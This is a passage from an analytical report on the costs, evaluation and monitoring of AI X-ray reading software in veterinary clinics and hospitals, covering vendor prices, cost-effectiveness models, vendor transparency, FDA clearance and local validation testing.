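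The problem could be smaller in radiology than in colonoscopy. An endoscopist has to search a moving picture while steering and can't go back to a fold of bowel after the procedure, whereas a radiologist or veterinarian can return to a still image as often as necessary. But a general practitioner who reads only a few X-rays a week gets little practice, and would get less by routinely looking at the AI's reading first.

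### Veterinary clinics

Very little published evidence comes from daily veterinary use. Vetology's timing study comes from the company's own teleradiologists, so it cannot show what happens in a general practice. The New York test of heart-failure software was closer to ordinary use, but Kim and colleagues did not track what the emergency veterinarians did with the reads or whether the dogs fared better.

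Vendors hold much more information than they have published. Vetology says it uses feedback from veterinarians and case reviews by its own radiologists to find weaknesses in its software, but its account omits the number of cases reviewed and the error rate. Those figures would be useful, though feedback alone would make the software look more accurate than it is, because veterinarians are more likely to discover and report a false alarm than a wrong "normal" read.

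## What the tools cost per examination and whether they pay back

Veterinary AI reads cost much less than a specialist's report. In September 2026, Vetology charged clinics $200 a month for unlimited reads of dog and cat X-rays, including image storage. The company calculates that a clinic pays $40 per examination if it sends five a month, $10 if it sends 20, and $4 if it sends 50. A report by one of its radiologists on a single body region started at $86, according to Vetology's *Free AI Radiology Screening for Vet and Tech Schools* (2026).

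SignalPET charged $10 per examination in 2021, according to a promotional trade article, dvm360's *Artificial Intelligence is revolutionizing veterinary medicine. Are you missing out?* At that rate, a clinic that X-rays fewer than 20 animals a month would pay less than Vetology's subscription, but the figure is five years old. According to its *Help Center*, SignalPET does not charge for set-up, hardware or technical support. The company also sells a fuller report called SignalSTAT. Its undated advertisement *Beyond a traditional radiology review* lists the report at $75 or less with a 45-minute turnaround, and another undated SignalPET advertisement lists it from $60.

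Some veterinary vendors do not advertise a price. Radimal, which combines AI reads with specialists' reports, offers group practices a custom quote, but its *Radiology Happiness* lists a price of $5 per case, after a free trial, for radiologists who use the company's reading tool for their own clients.

### What hospitals pay

Hospital prices are harder to find and vary far more. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts a licence for a single application at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, excluding installation. In the UK government's catalogue of cloud services, deepc lists a platform that runs more than 50 AI products at £5,000 to £150,000 per licence a year.

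Rad AI, whose software writes the summary section of a radiologist's report, lists a minimum fee of $165,000 a year for up to 150,000 reports. That is $1.10 per report for a hospital that uses the whole allowance, but $3.30 for one that writes 50,000. For larger customers, the fee falls from $0.98 to $0.59 per report as volume rises.

Public contracts give totals but rarely a price per examination. Find a Tender, the UK's official procurement service, records a 2024 contract with Lunit worth £351,703, about three quarters of it for software from Radiobotics. Stotles' *Provision of a Chest X Ray AI Imaging Solution* lists a £65,000 contract with Annalise for software to speed up the reporting of suspected lung cancer. Another hospital cannot use either total to judge its own quote without knowing how many X-rays the contract covers.

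The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on what is worth paying for, had the same problem when it assessed fracture software. Two companies gave it no price, so its analysts assumed £1 per scan in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025). The real prices are commercially confidential, according to NICE's *Resource impact summary report*. However, Radiobotics' *RBfracture*, an entry in an older edition of the government catalogue, gives a public list price for one of the tools of £2 a unit, twice what NICE assumed if a unit means a scan.

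A full report from a human radiologist can cost surprisingly little. The American teleradiology company National Diagnostic Imaging advertises reads from $12 per examination in its *2025 U.S. Teleradiology Prices & Radiology Reading Fees*. A hospital that pays $5 for an AI read is spending over 40% of that starting price, and it still has to pay its own radiologist.

### Costs that are not in the fee

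A veterinary clinic can install Vetology's software and train its staff in one session of 45 to 60 minutes, and the software works with the clinic's existing X-ray machine. In a hospital, the software has to work with the image archive, the reporting system and the hospital's security rules. Experts told NICE that this could cost from £1,200 to £120,000. They also said that NHS staff would have to collect data on the software's performance after installation.

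Set-up adds more to the cost of each scan at small sites. If a hospital spends £50,000 on set-up and uses the software for five years, that comes to 50p per scan at 20,000 scans a year and £5 per scan at 2,000. A rural minor injuries unit could pay more to connect the software than to have it read scans.

Other estimates of the full cost are rough. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* gives $100,000 to $500,000 for installation and $20,000 to $100,000 a year for maintenance, with little supporting detail. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites a report that one hospital platform with four tools cost $1.7 million over five years, including labour. That is $85,000 per tool per year. According to the same review, no known published analysis covered every stage from testing before purchase to monitoring afterwards.

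False alarms can cost more than the software. Based on the Rome chest X-ray test, Lunit's program would raise about 29 false alarms per 100 patients if 20 of them had an abnormality. If doctors dismissed nine in ten of these alarms and ordered a $200 CT scan for the rest, the unnecessary scans would add an average of $5.80 per X-ray.

### Net value per examination

All of these costs and benefits fit into one sum:

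net value per examination = gain from corrected decisions − harm from misled decisions + value of time saved − fee − added work

A corrected decision is one the clinician would have got wrong without the software, and a misled decision is one they would have got right without it. "Added work" covers set-up, training, checking alarms and any unnecessary tests that follow.

Calculating the first two terms requires putting a price on health. Economists usually measure health in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and set a limit on what a health system should pay for each one. NICE's analysts used a limit of £20,000 per QALY. A hospital that ignores these terms and counts only its own income and spending can reach a different answer from the same data.

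If a hospital pays $5 per examination for the software and values reading time at $5 a minute, the software has to save one minute per examination to pay for itself through speed alone. The radiologists at Northwestern saved 29 seconds per X-ray with draft reports, which would be worth about $2.40 at that rate. Software that saved as much time would pay for itself at $1.10 per report but not at $5.

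The value of a radiologist's time varies a great deal between countries. A Swedish hospital in one of the economic studies below paid €79 an hour for it, or €1.32 a minute. At that rate, a tool that costs €5 per examination would have to save nearly four minutes to cover its fee, but the hospital's radiologists take only about two minutes to read a mammogram.

The next table adds the other terms. Every input is hypothetical.

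| Hypothetical hospital input | Value per examination |
|---|---|
| Corrected decisions: 2 per 1,000, worth $2,000 each | +$4.00 |
| Misled decisions: 1 per 2,000, costing $2,000 each | −$1.00 |
| Reading time saved: 30 seconds at $5 a minute | +$2.50 |
| Fee | −$5.00 |
| Checking false alarms: 5 per 100, one minute each | −$0.25 |
| Unnecessary scans: 1 per 100, at $200 each | −$2.00 |
| Net value | −$1.75 |

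The hospital loses $1.75 per examination. One more corrected decision per 1,000 examinations would turn that loss into a gain of 25 cents, as would avoiding all the unnecessary scans. Lowering the fee from $5 to $4 would still leave a loss.

The saved time is also worth $2.50 only if someone uses it. A radiologist who saves 30 seconds on each of 100 X-rays gains 50 minutes in a day. The hospital benefits financially if the radiologist reads more examinations, or if it can stop paying for overtime or temporary staff. A less hurried afternoon may be good for the radiologist's accuracy and morale, but it does not help the hospital pay for the tool.

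### AI on every X-ray or a specialist for the doubtful ones

For $200 a month, a veterinary clinic could buy either AI reads for all its X-rays or two specialist reports at $86 each. The AI subscription saves money once it replaces three specialist reports a month, but the clinic would then lose the specialist's opinion on the images its veterinarians found hardest.

Suppose a clinic X-rays 50 animals a month, and its veterinarians, without help, would make the wrong treatment decision for six of them. With AI on all 50, they correct three of those decisions but change one right decision to a wrong one. With teleradiology, they send the five cases they are least sure about, which include three of the six mistakes, and the specialist corrects all three. Each correct decision is worth $300, and a veterinarian's time is worth $2 a minute. Reading an AI report takes one minute, and preparing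 a case for the specialist takes five. These inputs are hypothetical, except for the two vendor prices.

| Per month | AI on all 50 | Teleradiology on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $200 | $430 |
| Veterinarians' added time | $100 | $50 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 3 | 3 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Net gain from decisions | $600 | $900 |
| Net value | $300 | $420 |
| Net value per X-ray taken | $6.00 | $8.40 |

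Teleradiology is worth more than AI, even though its fees are more than twice as high, because AI leads to one wrong decision. Without that decision, AI would be worth $600 a month, and with two such decisions it would be worth nothing.

The comparison also depends on how well veterinarians recognize which images they might misread. If the five images they send include only two of the six mistakes, teleradiology is worth $120 and AI is the better choice. The best argument for using AI on every X-ray is that it can catch an error in an image that nobody thought was difficult. We don't know how often it does so in general practice, because the veterinary tests did not record what practitioners would have decided.

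Valuing every decision at $300 is also a simplification. A missed bowel obstruction costs far more than a missed bony spur, and the services in the Murdoch test often missed obstructions. Speed matters too, since a routine specialist report takes a day and an AI read takes minutes.

A clinic can use AI on every examination and pay for a specialist's report when the veterinarian disagrees with the software's reading. The cost then depends on how often they differ. Three extra reports a month would add $258, which is more than the AI subscription.

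### The fracture tools assessed by NICE

NICE's analysts compared doctors reading X-rays with and without AI for injuries of the wrist and hand, the ankle and foot, and the hip. For each product, they estimated the change in patients' health and subtracted the health the NHS could have gained by spending the same money elsewhere. The result was positive for BoneView, RBfracture and TechCare Alert, but most of the confidence intervals included zero, so a net loss was still possible.

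Changing the fee by less than £3 per scan or adding a £50,000 set-up cost made little difference to the result. Only changes to diagnostic accuracy mattered. Rayvolve had a negative balance because the analysts assigned it a specificity of 67% to 75%, against 87% for unaided readers. Its maker objected that these figures came from an outdated version. Rayvolve's specificity was 90% in the more recent Munich test, which supports the company's point and shows how quickly such an evaluation can go out of date.

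Some of the model's assumptions probably made AI look worse than it is. In the model, a patient with a missed fracture only suffered pain and came back two to four weeks later, but a delay can mean a more complicated operation. A false alarm about a hip led to unnecessary surgery, whereas doctors would normally order a CT or MRI scan first. Other inputs probably made AI look better than it is. The unaided readers in the underlying studies missed more fractures than NICE's experts would expect in practice, which left AI more room to help.

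NICE concluded that the tools could plausibly be cost-effective. In January 2025, it allowed the NHS to use four of them for two years, provided the companies collect better evidence and each product passes the NHS's digital checks. None of the studies it reviewed took place in British urgent care. NICE also expected less benefit where a specialist reports the X-ray before the patient goes home, because a missed fracture then has less time to do harm.

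### Three evaluations of breast screening

Economists have studied mammography most closely, and their results differ mainly because AI does a different job in each country. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) used early results from the MASAI trial. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) modelled a programme in which AI replaces the second radiologist. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) modelled American screening with 3D mammography, where AI is added to the usual reading.

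| | Sweden | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings that AI replaces | One of two, in 70% of examinations | One of two, in all examinations | None |
| AI fee, and cost of a radiologist's reading | €1.90 and €2.70 | SGD 5 and SGD 17.50 | – |
| Change in total cost per 1,000 women | −€59,320 | −SGD 31,600 | +$936,430 |
| QALYs gained per 1,000 women | 10.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The Swedish hospital paid €1.90 per examination for Transpara and saved the same amount in reading time. It used a second radiologist only for the 30% of examinations with the highest risk scores, so AI removed 0.7 readings per examination. Lyth and colleagues estimated that over a lifetime of screening, the saved reading time would be worth €20,703 per 1,000 women and the licence would cost €20,840.

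The hospital could do slightly better by copying MASAI more closely. Radiologists in the trial's AI group made 0.92 fewer readings per woman than those in the control group. At Swedish prices, the saved readings are worth about €2.50 per woman, or 60 cents more than the fee.

All of the €59,320 saving comes from cheaper cancer treatment, which is a weak part of the model. Lyth and colleagues assumed that each extra cancer found at screening meant one fewer interval cancer, which roughly halved the number of interval cancers in the model. In MASAI's final results, published later, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

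The model also did not account for overdiagnosis, which adds treatment costs without improving health. Lyth and colleagues calculated a 95% probability that AI both saves money and improves health. They varied the numbers in the model but kept the doubtful assumption, so the true probability must be lower. If AI improves detection less than they assumed, the tool costs the Swedish hospital about as much as it saves, but it still eases a shortage of radiologists. Lyth and colleagues suggest that the shortage alone might justify using it.

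Relying more on AI lowered screening costs in the Swedish model, but not always total costs. Total costs were higher and the health gain was smaller when one radiologist and the software read every examination than when a second radiologist also read the riskiest 30%. When AI alone read the low-risk examinations and one radiologist read the rest, screening costs fell by €29,376 per 1,000 women, but the gain in QALYs fell from 10.8 to 5.2.

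In Singapore, a radiologist's reading costs three and a half times as much as the AI fee, so replacing one reading with AI saves SGD 12.50 per mammogram. The published false-alarm figures imply roughly 38,000 mammograms for the 10,000 women in the model. At that volume, cheaper readings could account for the whole saving of SGD 316,000, even if AI made screening no more accurate. This makes the result more robust than the Swedish one.

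The Singapore result depends on specificity more than on any other input. Goh and colleagues assumed that a radiologist with AI would have a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 95.4% for two radiologists. When they modelled AI reading alone, with a specificity of 89.3%, the number of healthy women recalled rose from 1,761 to 4,097 and total costs rose by SGD 1.35 million. The extra health gain still cost less per QALY than Singapore's usual limit.

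In the American model, AI could not save any readings. Over a lifetime of screening, it prevented 49 false alarms, about two missed cancers and 0.13 deaths per 1,000 women. Each QALY cost $303,279, three times the researchers' limit of $100,000. Part of the reason was that AI detected 21% more non-invasive cancers, which are expensive to treat even though many would never have done harm.

All three models depend on accuracy figures that may not hold elsewhere, and none tracked real patients' bills. MASAI could eventually supply such data. Its lead researcher, Lång, told ecancer in 2026 that cost-effectiveness studies were still needed.

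### Who pays and who gains

A tool can be good value for a health system and still lose money for the department that buys it. In the Swedish model, screening costs rose by €552 per 1,000 women while cancer treatment costs fell by €59,872. A screening unit with its own budget would bear the increase without receiving the savings. The same problem arises with fracture software if radiology pays for the licence but the emergency department benefits from fewer patients coming back in pain.

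American hospitals rarely receive extra money for using AI. When Isidro and Jha (2020) reviewed the market, neither Medicare nor private insurers paid for AI. Five years later, 14% of the organisations in Black Book Research's *Black Book RSNA Flash Poll* reported additional payment clearly tied to AI.

Some companies charge the patient directly. RT Medical, a trade blog, reports that the American imaging company SimonMed began selling AI analyses of CT and MRI scans in May 2026 for $50 to $80 each. For $50, for example, the software estimates bone density from a CT scan the patient was already having. The company earns the fee whether or not the result changes the patient's treatment.

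Veterinary clinics can do the same with pet owners. In Vetology's *Won't Break the Bank*, a clinic reports that owners are more willing to pay for X-rays when they receive a written report, and "will even pay a small fee" for the AI evaluation. If a clinic with 20 examinations a month charged owners $15 for each read, it would make $100 a month after paying for the subscription. It would make the same profit even if every read were wrong, so a clinic can't judge from this income whether the reads help its animals.

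Follow-up tests create a similar conflict. An unnecessary CT scan costs an insurer or a patient money but brings in income for a hospital that charges for each scan. The four-tool hospital platform had a positive return because it led to additional procedures, but that return does not measure whether the procedures helped patients. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* warns that a children's hospital could expect a loss because it carries out far fewer examinations.

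### Returns that hospitals can measure

Vendors often present a return-on-investment model to hospitals considering a purchase. *Unlocking the Value* (Bharadwaj, Nicola and colleagues, 2024) is an older, vendor-linked example for a hospital platform. According to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, such models typically count shorter triage, waiting and reporting times as benefits of AI. Assuming that saved time has value is risky. In the LungIMPACT trial, X-ray reports arrived 13 hours sooner but patients started treatment no earlier, so a model that assigned a monetary value to those hours would have included a benefit that patients did not receive.

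Independent evidence is scarce. A systematic review by Isabel Molwitz and colleagues, which RSNA described in May 2026, started with 1,879 AI studies from nearly 15 years, but only 1% measured economic results explicitly enough to be included. About a tenth of those were modelling studies, and Molwitz said such models often show lower costs than real-world data do.

The review found that AI tends to pay for itself where a hospital handles many examinations, where staff are scarce and where the software is at least as accurate as people. In lung cancer screening, for example, the most favourable study found savings of up to $242 per patient. Molwitz warned that software that is economical in a national programme may not be in a small private practice, and she recommended fixed prices over pay-per-use contracts. A fixed price suits a busy clinic, but at five X-rays a month, each examination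 on the Vetology subscription costs four times SignalPET's old price.

Eliot Siegel, who co-wrote a commentary on the review, expects the quickest returns from software that handles text, for example by summarizing earlier reports or drafting routine normal ones. This fits the evidence from daily use, where draft reports saved time more reliably than detection software. He also calls the value of AI in acute stroke "undeniable". The Houston trial showed a gain in speed but no clear improvement in patients' independence.

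Most hospitals that use imaging AI have not shown that it pays for itself. Black Book Research surveyed 212 hospital and radiology leaders in November 2025, of whom 187 had AI in use or on trial. Only 24% of those 187 said they had measured a positive financial return. The other 76% either believed they had a positive return but had not calculated it, saw no return or a negative one, or had never measured it.

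Poor measurement explains part of this result. Only 30% of the organisations formally reviewed the finances within a year of adopting AI, while 32% did so later and 38% had no review process. Even if every organisation that quantified a return had a review process, they would make up only about four in ten of the organisations with one.

Only 12% of respondents had cut spending on radiologists or temporary cover and kept the savings, which may help explain why financial returns are hard to find. Another 24% had avoided hiring or moved staff to other work without reducing costs, and 42% saw no measurable effect. Yet 59% named faster reporting among the main benefits. Many hospitals seem to have used the time saved to keep up with rising demand, which can benefit patients but does not appear as a saving in the accounts.

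The survey took six days, relied on what managers said and drew mostly on large hospitals, so its percentages are a poor guide for small imaging centres and can't be applied to veterinary practices. But finance chiefs and department heads have little reason to hide a good result, and many had already chosen to buy AI tools. When asked what they would cut first under budget pressure, 34% named new AI tools, more than named any other item.

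## What a clinic can find out before and after buying

A clinic can't work out what a tool is worth without knowing how often it will be right about the clinic's own patients. An American hospital can at least start with the documents the FDA requires from the manufacturer, but a veterinary clinic depends on what the vendor chooses to publish, which is usually very little.

### What veterinary vendors publish

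*A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) examined the public web pages of 71 veterinary AI products on sale in North America in November 2025. Nineteen products read images, 47 handled text (drafting clinical notes, for example) and five did other specialised jobs. Brundage saved a copy of each website so that later edits could not affect the results, and looked for 25 pieces of information drawn mainly from guidelines for AI in human medicine. These included the number of training images, the results of tests on patients not included in the training data, and the software's known weaknesses.

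A product scored a point only for specific information. A phrase such as "world-class accuracy" did not count, and neither did a percentage with no sample size, margin of error or citation. The average score was 6.4%, or between one and two of the 25 items. Brundage found none of the information for 45 of the 71 products.

Imaging vendors disclosed more than the others, but most still left out the basics.

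| Information on the public pages | Imaging vendors, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed evidence or accuracy figures | 7 (36.8%) |
| A test set separate from the training images | 5 |
| Confidence intervals | 3 |
| Known failures | 1 |
| A check for worse results in some groups of animals | 1 |
| Species, breed, age and sex of the training animals | 0 |

Only one of the 71 vendors described the animals in its training data, and it sold text software. A clinic that treats many bulldogs could not find out from any imaging vendor's website how many bulldogs were in the training data.

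Even the seven vendors with evidence may have tested only a small part of what they sell. Brundage warns of a "halo effect", in which a good result for one condition makes buyers trust dozens of findings that nobody has tested. This is risky because a program's accuracy can vary by condition. Vetology's program, for example, detected fluid around the lungs in nine in ten dogs that had it, but lung nodules in little more than half of the dogs that had them.

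The audit measured how much vendors disclose, not how accurate their products are. Brundage looked only at public pages, so a vendor that sends a thorough test report to every serious buyer could have scored zero. Brundage also did all the scoring alone, and rescoring 14 products a week later gave nearly identical results, but that check could miss a mistake made both times.

The highest published score, 55.6%, is also odd, because 25 items worth one point each would make every score a multiple of 4%. It may come from a second scale in the paper that gives safety information more weight. These problems could change individual scores, but if most vendors published good evidence, the scores would probably still show it.

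### The radiology colleges' standard

In a 2025 joint position statement, the American College of Veterinary Radiology (ACVR) and its European counterpart concluded that no commercial AI imaging product met their standards. According to the text in ACVR's *Artificial Intelligence*, veterinary practices should not use AI software unless it keeps patient data secure and allows monitoring after installation. Vendors should disclose their methods and the images they used for training and testing.

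A product could be excellent and still fail because its developer kept the training data secret. The statement also names no products, so a buyer can't tell which came close to passing. The colleges represent specialists whose paid reports compete with AI reads, which gives them a commercial reason to be strict. But Brundage, who declared no such interest, found the same gaps in what vendors publish.

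The colleges want a qualified veterinary professional to be involved whenever a practice uses AI, and consider board-certified radiologists best suited to judge its output. Few general practices could have a radiologist do this. A clinic that sent every AI read to one would be paying for teleradiology anyway and would have little reason to buy the software.

### Vetology's reply

In January 2026, Vetology (2026) responded to the colleges by publishing results for each of the at least 89 conditions its software checks for. The company said it was the first in veterinary imaging to do so. The table shows five of the results for dogs.

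| Finding in dogs | Affected dogs in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive reads that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 162 | 89.5% | 92.1% | 11.9% |
| Large amount of fluid around the lungs | 235 | 87.2% | 96.7% | 21.9% |
| Enlarged left atrium of the heart | 983 | 84.4% | 83.5% | 11.2% |
| Swollen small bowel, suggesting obstruction | 2,293 | 69.6% | 76.9% | 2.8% |
| Thickened airways (bronchial pattern) | 1,181 | 52.2% | 60.6% | 8.4% |

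Vetology's separate results for each finding are much more useful than a single accuracy figure, because a clinic can see which reads to distrust. The program is little better than chance at recognising thickened airways, and Vetology deserves credit for publishing such a poor result.

Vetology announced 89.5% sensitivity for heart failure "across 10,951 cases", but only 162 of those dogs had heart failure, and sensitivity is calculated from those 162 alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%.

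Vetology bases its predictive values on its own case records, in which 1.2% of cases involved heart failure, compared with nearly 10% in the New York emergency department. At that rate, only 12% of the heart failure alarms would be right, compared with 56% in New York.

A clinic should therefore recalculate these values for the patients it would use the software on. Obstruction appears in 0.93% of the cases in Vetology's records, which include dogs X-rayed for many other reasons. If 20 of 100 vomiting dogs were obstructed, software with the published accuracy would find 14 of them and raise about 18 false alarms. About 43% of its positive reads would be right, compared with 2.8% at the rate in Vetology's records.

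False alarms add up across a report. Vetology lists 22 findings for the dog's abdomen. If its program reported everything it flagged, a dog with none of the 22 would receive about five false findings on average. The real number could be much lower, because Vetology may filter the flags before it writes the report, and healthy dogs may trigger fewer flags than the patients in the test did. A clinic can get a rough estimate during a free trial by submitting X-rays of a dozen healthy dogs.

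Vetology's figures also differ between lists. For mineral or metal material in a dog's small bowel, these results show a sensitivity of 58.4% and a specificity of 70.9%, while another Vetology list, *Full Metrics by Condition*, shows 71.8% and 94.6%. At those specificities, the software would wrongly flag about 29 of every 100 unaffected dogs by the first list and about five by the second. The company updates its figures when it retests the software, so the lists may describe different versions, and a buyer should ask which one the clinic will get.

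The program's reads were scored against radiologists' labels, not against surgery or CT. Vetology reports that radiologists agreed with each other only 54% of the time on whether the left atrium was enlarged. The program's 84.4% sensitivity is the share of cases labeled as enlarged that it also flagged, and another radiologist might have disputed some of those labels. The figures also leave out any disease that the radiologists missed.

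Vetology also chose the cases and did the marking. Its results page describes 300,000 cases as the foundation of the software, while its announcement refers to 300,000 test cases, so a buyer has reason to ask whether any animals were in both the training and test sets. Vetology has invited independent researchers to validate the software, and their results would be stronger evidence than its own.

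Any clinic can ask other vendors for the same information. The College of Veterinarians of Ontario, the province's veterinary regulator, suggests in *Use of Medical Devices Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asking who designed the software, how the company trained and tested it, how well it did and how the company monitors it now. A vendor that cannot answer these questions probably does not know how its product performs in general practice.

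### What clearance tells a hospital

Most AI software for reading human medical images reaches the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to June 2024 and found that 97% had gone through 510(k). The procedure does not require independent clinical data on safety or performance, although the rules for some products require more evidence.

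The FDA publishes a summary of each submission. Sivakumar and colleagues found summaries for 717 radiology devices. Of these, 208 (29%) described clinical testing, 56 (8%) described a test in which a person used the software, and 33 (5%) described a prospective test, in which researchers collect new cases instead of using old ones. Six described all three. Some manufacturers may have done tests that the summaries omit, so the true shares could be higher.

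Evidence about patients' health is rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 to registered trials, including 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices. Three of the 34 trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The team found the trials through links on the FDA's pages, which can easily miss research done after clearance, so the real totals are probably higher.

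FDA review still protects buyers from some weak products. According to Carey, the agency looked back at every product it had cleared over several years in one category of detection or diagnostic software. It had initially put every application on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, though many of the companies had already obtained clearance for similar software. No one checks veterinary products this way before they go on sale.

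The FDA drew on that experience in April 2026 when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition to let some companies with an earlier clearance sell new radiology software without review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency was also worried about false results and the limits of monitoring products already on sale. The FDA had relaxed its rules in January for some software that supports clinical decisions. But software that analyses images directly still counts as a medical device, as the researcher Bill Lotter explained to Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

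A hospital should ask the vendor for the FDA summary and the instructions for use, which have to describe how the software performed in the tests for clearance. A "breakthrough" designation does not mean the software has been cleared. The hospital should also ask whether the FDA has approved a plan for future changes. Such a plan lets the company make certain updates without a new application, so the software may change after the hospital has tested it.

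### Testing the software on past cases

A clinic can use its own records to answer questions that a vendor or regulator can't, because the records come from its own patients and X-ray machine. The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for American radiologists, recommends in its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that practices test software on local data and agree beforehand on what counts as acceptable. Setting a target in advance makes it harder to excuse a poor result later. The advice is for human medicine, but a veterinary clinic could use the same method.

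A clinic that wants help with blocked bowels might require the software to find at least nine in ten complete obstructions and raise no more than 15 false alarms per 100 unobstructed dogs. It would then list the vomiting dogs it X-rayed over the past few years whose outcomes it knows. Surgery, CT or a post-mortem examination can confirm an obstruction. A dog that recovered without surgery and was still well a few weeks later can count as unobstructed.

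The list should include dogs whose obstruction the vets missed at first, because AI might have helped in those cases. It should also include crooked and badly exposed X-rays. The clinic should leave out any images it once sent to the same vendor for a specialist's report, since the vendor may have used them to train its AI.

A random sample of past cases would contain very few obstructions, so the clinic can use every obstructed dog it can find and a random selection of the others. It then has to recalculate the predictive values using the proportion of obstructed dogs in its usual caseload.

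Next, someone at the clinic runs the images through the software without using the results to guide care. If the software accepts a patient history, it should get only what the vet knew at the first visit. The tester records the date, the software version and any images it rejects, then compares each result with what the vet wrote at the time. The software might have helped in cases where only it found an obstruction, and its wrong "normal" could have done harm where only the vet found one.

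The clinic should then list the misses by severity, because some matter more than others. Suppose the software missed obstructions in six dogs. Four were so ill that any vet would have scanned them anyway. One had a partial blockage that cleared without surgery. The last had a complete obstruction but looked fairly well, and the vet had also thought its X-ray was normal. Another product could miss eight obstructions and still be safer if all eight dogs were so obviously ill that a vet would have scanned them anyway. The clinic should list false alarms by severity too, since one might lead to a quick second look and another to an unnecessary operation.

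### How many cases are enough

If the software finds 24 of 30 obstructions, its measured sensitivity is 80%. With so few dogs, the true figure could be quite different. A simple way to estimate the 95% confidence interval is to add two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses, which gives 26 out of 34, or 76.5%. The margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.765 × 0.235 ÷ 34) = 14.3 percentage points.

The interval runs from about 62% to 91%, so the software may miss anywhere from about one obstruction in ten to nearly four in ten. A clinic might judge the software very differently depending on where in that range the true rate falls.

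More cases would narrow the range, but a small clinic would wait a long time for them. The next table is for a clinic that does 50 X-ray examinations a month, assuming that 0.93% of them show an obstruction, as in Vetology's records, and that the software finds 80% of the obstructions.

| Obstructed dogs | Found | 95% confidence interval | Examinations needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
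| 10 | 8 | 48% to 95% | 1,100 | 2 years |
| 30 | 24 | 62% to 91% | 3,200 | 5 years |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 10,800 | 18 years |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% | 26,900 | 45 years |

Few clinics could follow up every dog, so the real wait would be longer. An emergency hospital would collect cases much faster. A clinic that wanted separate figures for cats, or for small and large dogs, would need this many cases in each group.

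Even if the software found all 30 obstructions in a small test, it could still miss about one in ten in practice.

A small test is better at exposing an exaggerated claim. If a vendor advertises 95% sensitivity and the software misses six of 30 obstructions, the claim is almost certainly wrong for that clinic's patients. Software that was really 95% sensitive would miss six or more in only about one such test in 300.

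False alarms are also easier to measure, because unobstructed dogs are common. If the software correctly clears 108 of 120 such dogs, its specificity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. A clinic could collect that many cases within a few years and would then at least know how much extra work to expect from false alarms.

### Monitoring after purchase

A test result applies only to the version tested, and performance can drift even if the software stays the same. The American College of Radiology recommends that practices keep a list of all their AI tools, with the version, start date and test results for each, and review their performance. It also suggests tracking how often clinicians override the software. A vet who never overrides it may have stopped looking critically at the images, and the clinic gains nothing from the subscription if the vet always overrides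 it.

The easiest way for a small clinic to check for software changes is to keep its test images and run them again every few months. The images are the same, so any different results must come from the software. Even 30 cases can reveal an update, although they are too few to measure accuracy well. This check is particularly useful with a product such as SignalPET, which has no version numbers.

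Another useful warning sign is a change in the share of examinations that the software flags, which the clinic can track without knowing any diagnoses. If the share rises from 20% to 35% in a month, the software, the X-ray machine or the mix of patients has probably changed. A stable share is only weak evidence that the software is still accurate, because it could be missing more disease while raising more false alarms.

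To find wrong "normal" reads, the clinic has to contact owners. It could phone the owner of every vomiting dog sent home after a "normal" read three days later to ask how the dog is. With five such dogs a month, the calls would take perhaps half an hour a month. The clinic would also learn of obstructions that its vets had missed when reading images without AI.

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 authorised AI devices in which 6% were later involved in recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. A hospital can check the FDA's recall notices for the products it uses. But veterinary boards know of no established place to report errors in veterinary software, so a clinic may never learn of problems that earlier buyers had.

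### Sharing cases between clinics

Clinics with too few cases could pool them. Twenty clinics with five obstructed dogs each would have 100, enough to narrow the interval to 71–87%. They would have to define an obstruction the same way and test the same version of the software. The independent test at Murdoch University used X-rays from several general practices and still had only 53 dogs. A corporate group that owns hundreds of clinics could collect far more cases from its own records.

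Human radiology already has a registry, Assess-AI, that practices can connect to their systems to monitor AI tools. In comments to the FDA in February 2026, the American College of Radiology argued that accreditation could add safeguards beyond the regulation of manufacturers and devices. Accreditation would show that a hospital chooses and monitors its software carefully, but not that a particular product is accurate.

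Veterinary medicine has nothing comparable yet. Brundage proposes an independent body, provisionally called VetAI-Trust, that would check vendors' claims and accredit only products with reproducible results. Vendors would also have to publish a standard label describing the animals used in training, the test results and the product's known weaknesses. This would spare clinics from checking the claims themselves, which most cannot do well, but somebody would have to fund the body. If vendors funded it, it would need protection from pressure to accredit their products.

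### Who answers for an error

The American Association of Veterinary State Boards represents the bodies that license vets in the United States and Canada. Its *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025) warns vets that errors arising from AI "fall solely on them and the Veterinary Facility". Ontario's regulator similarly holds that a vet who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

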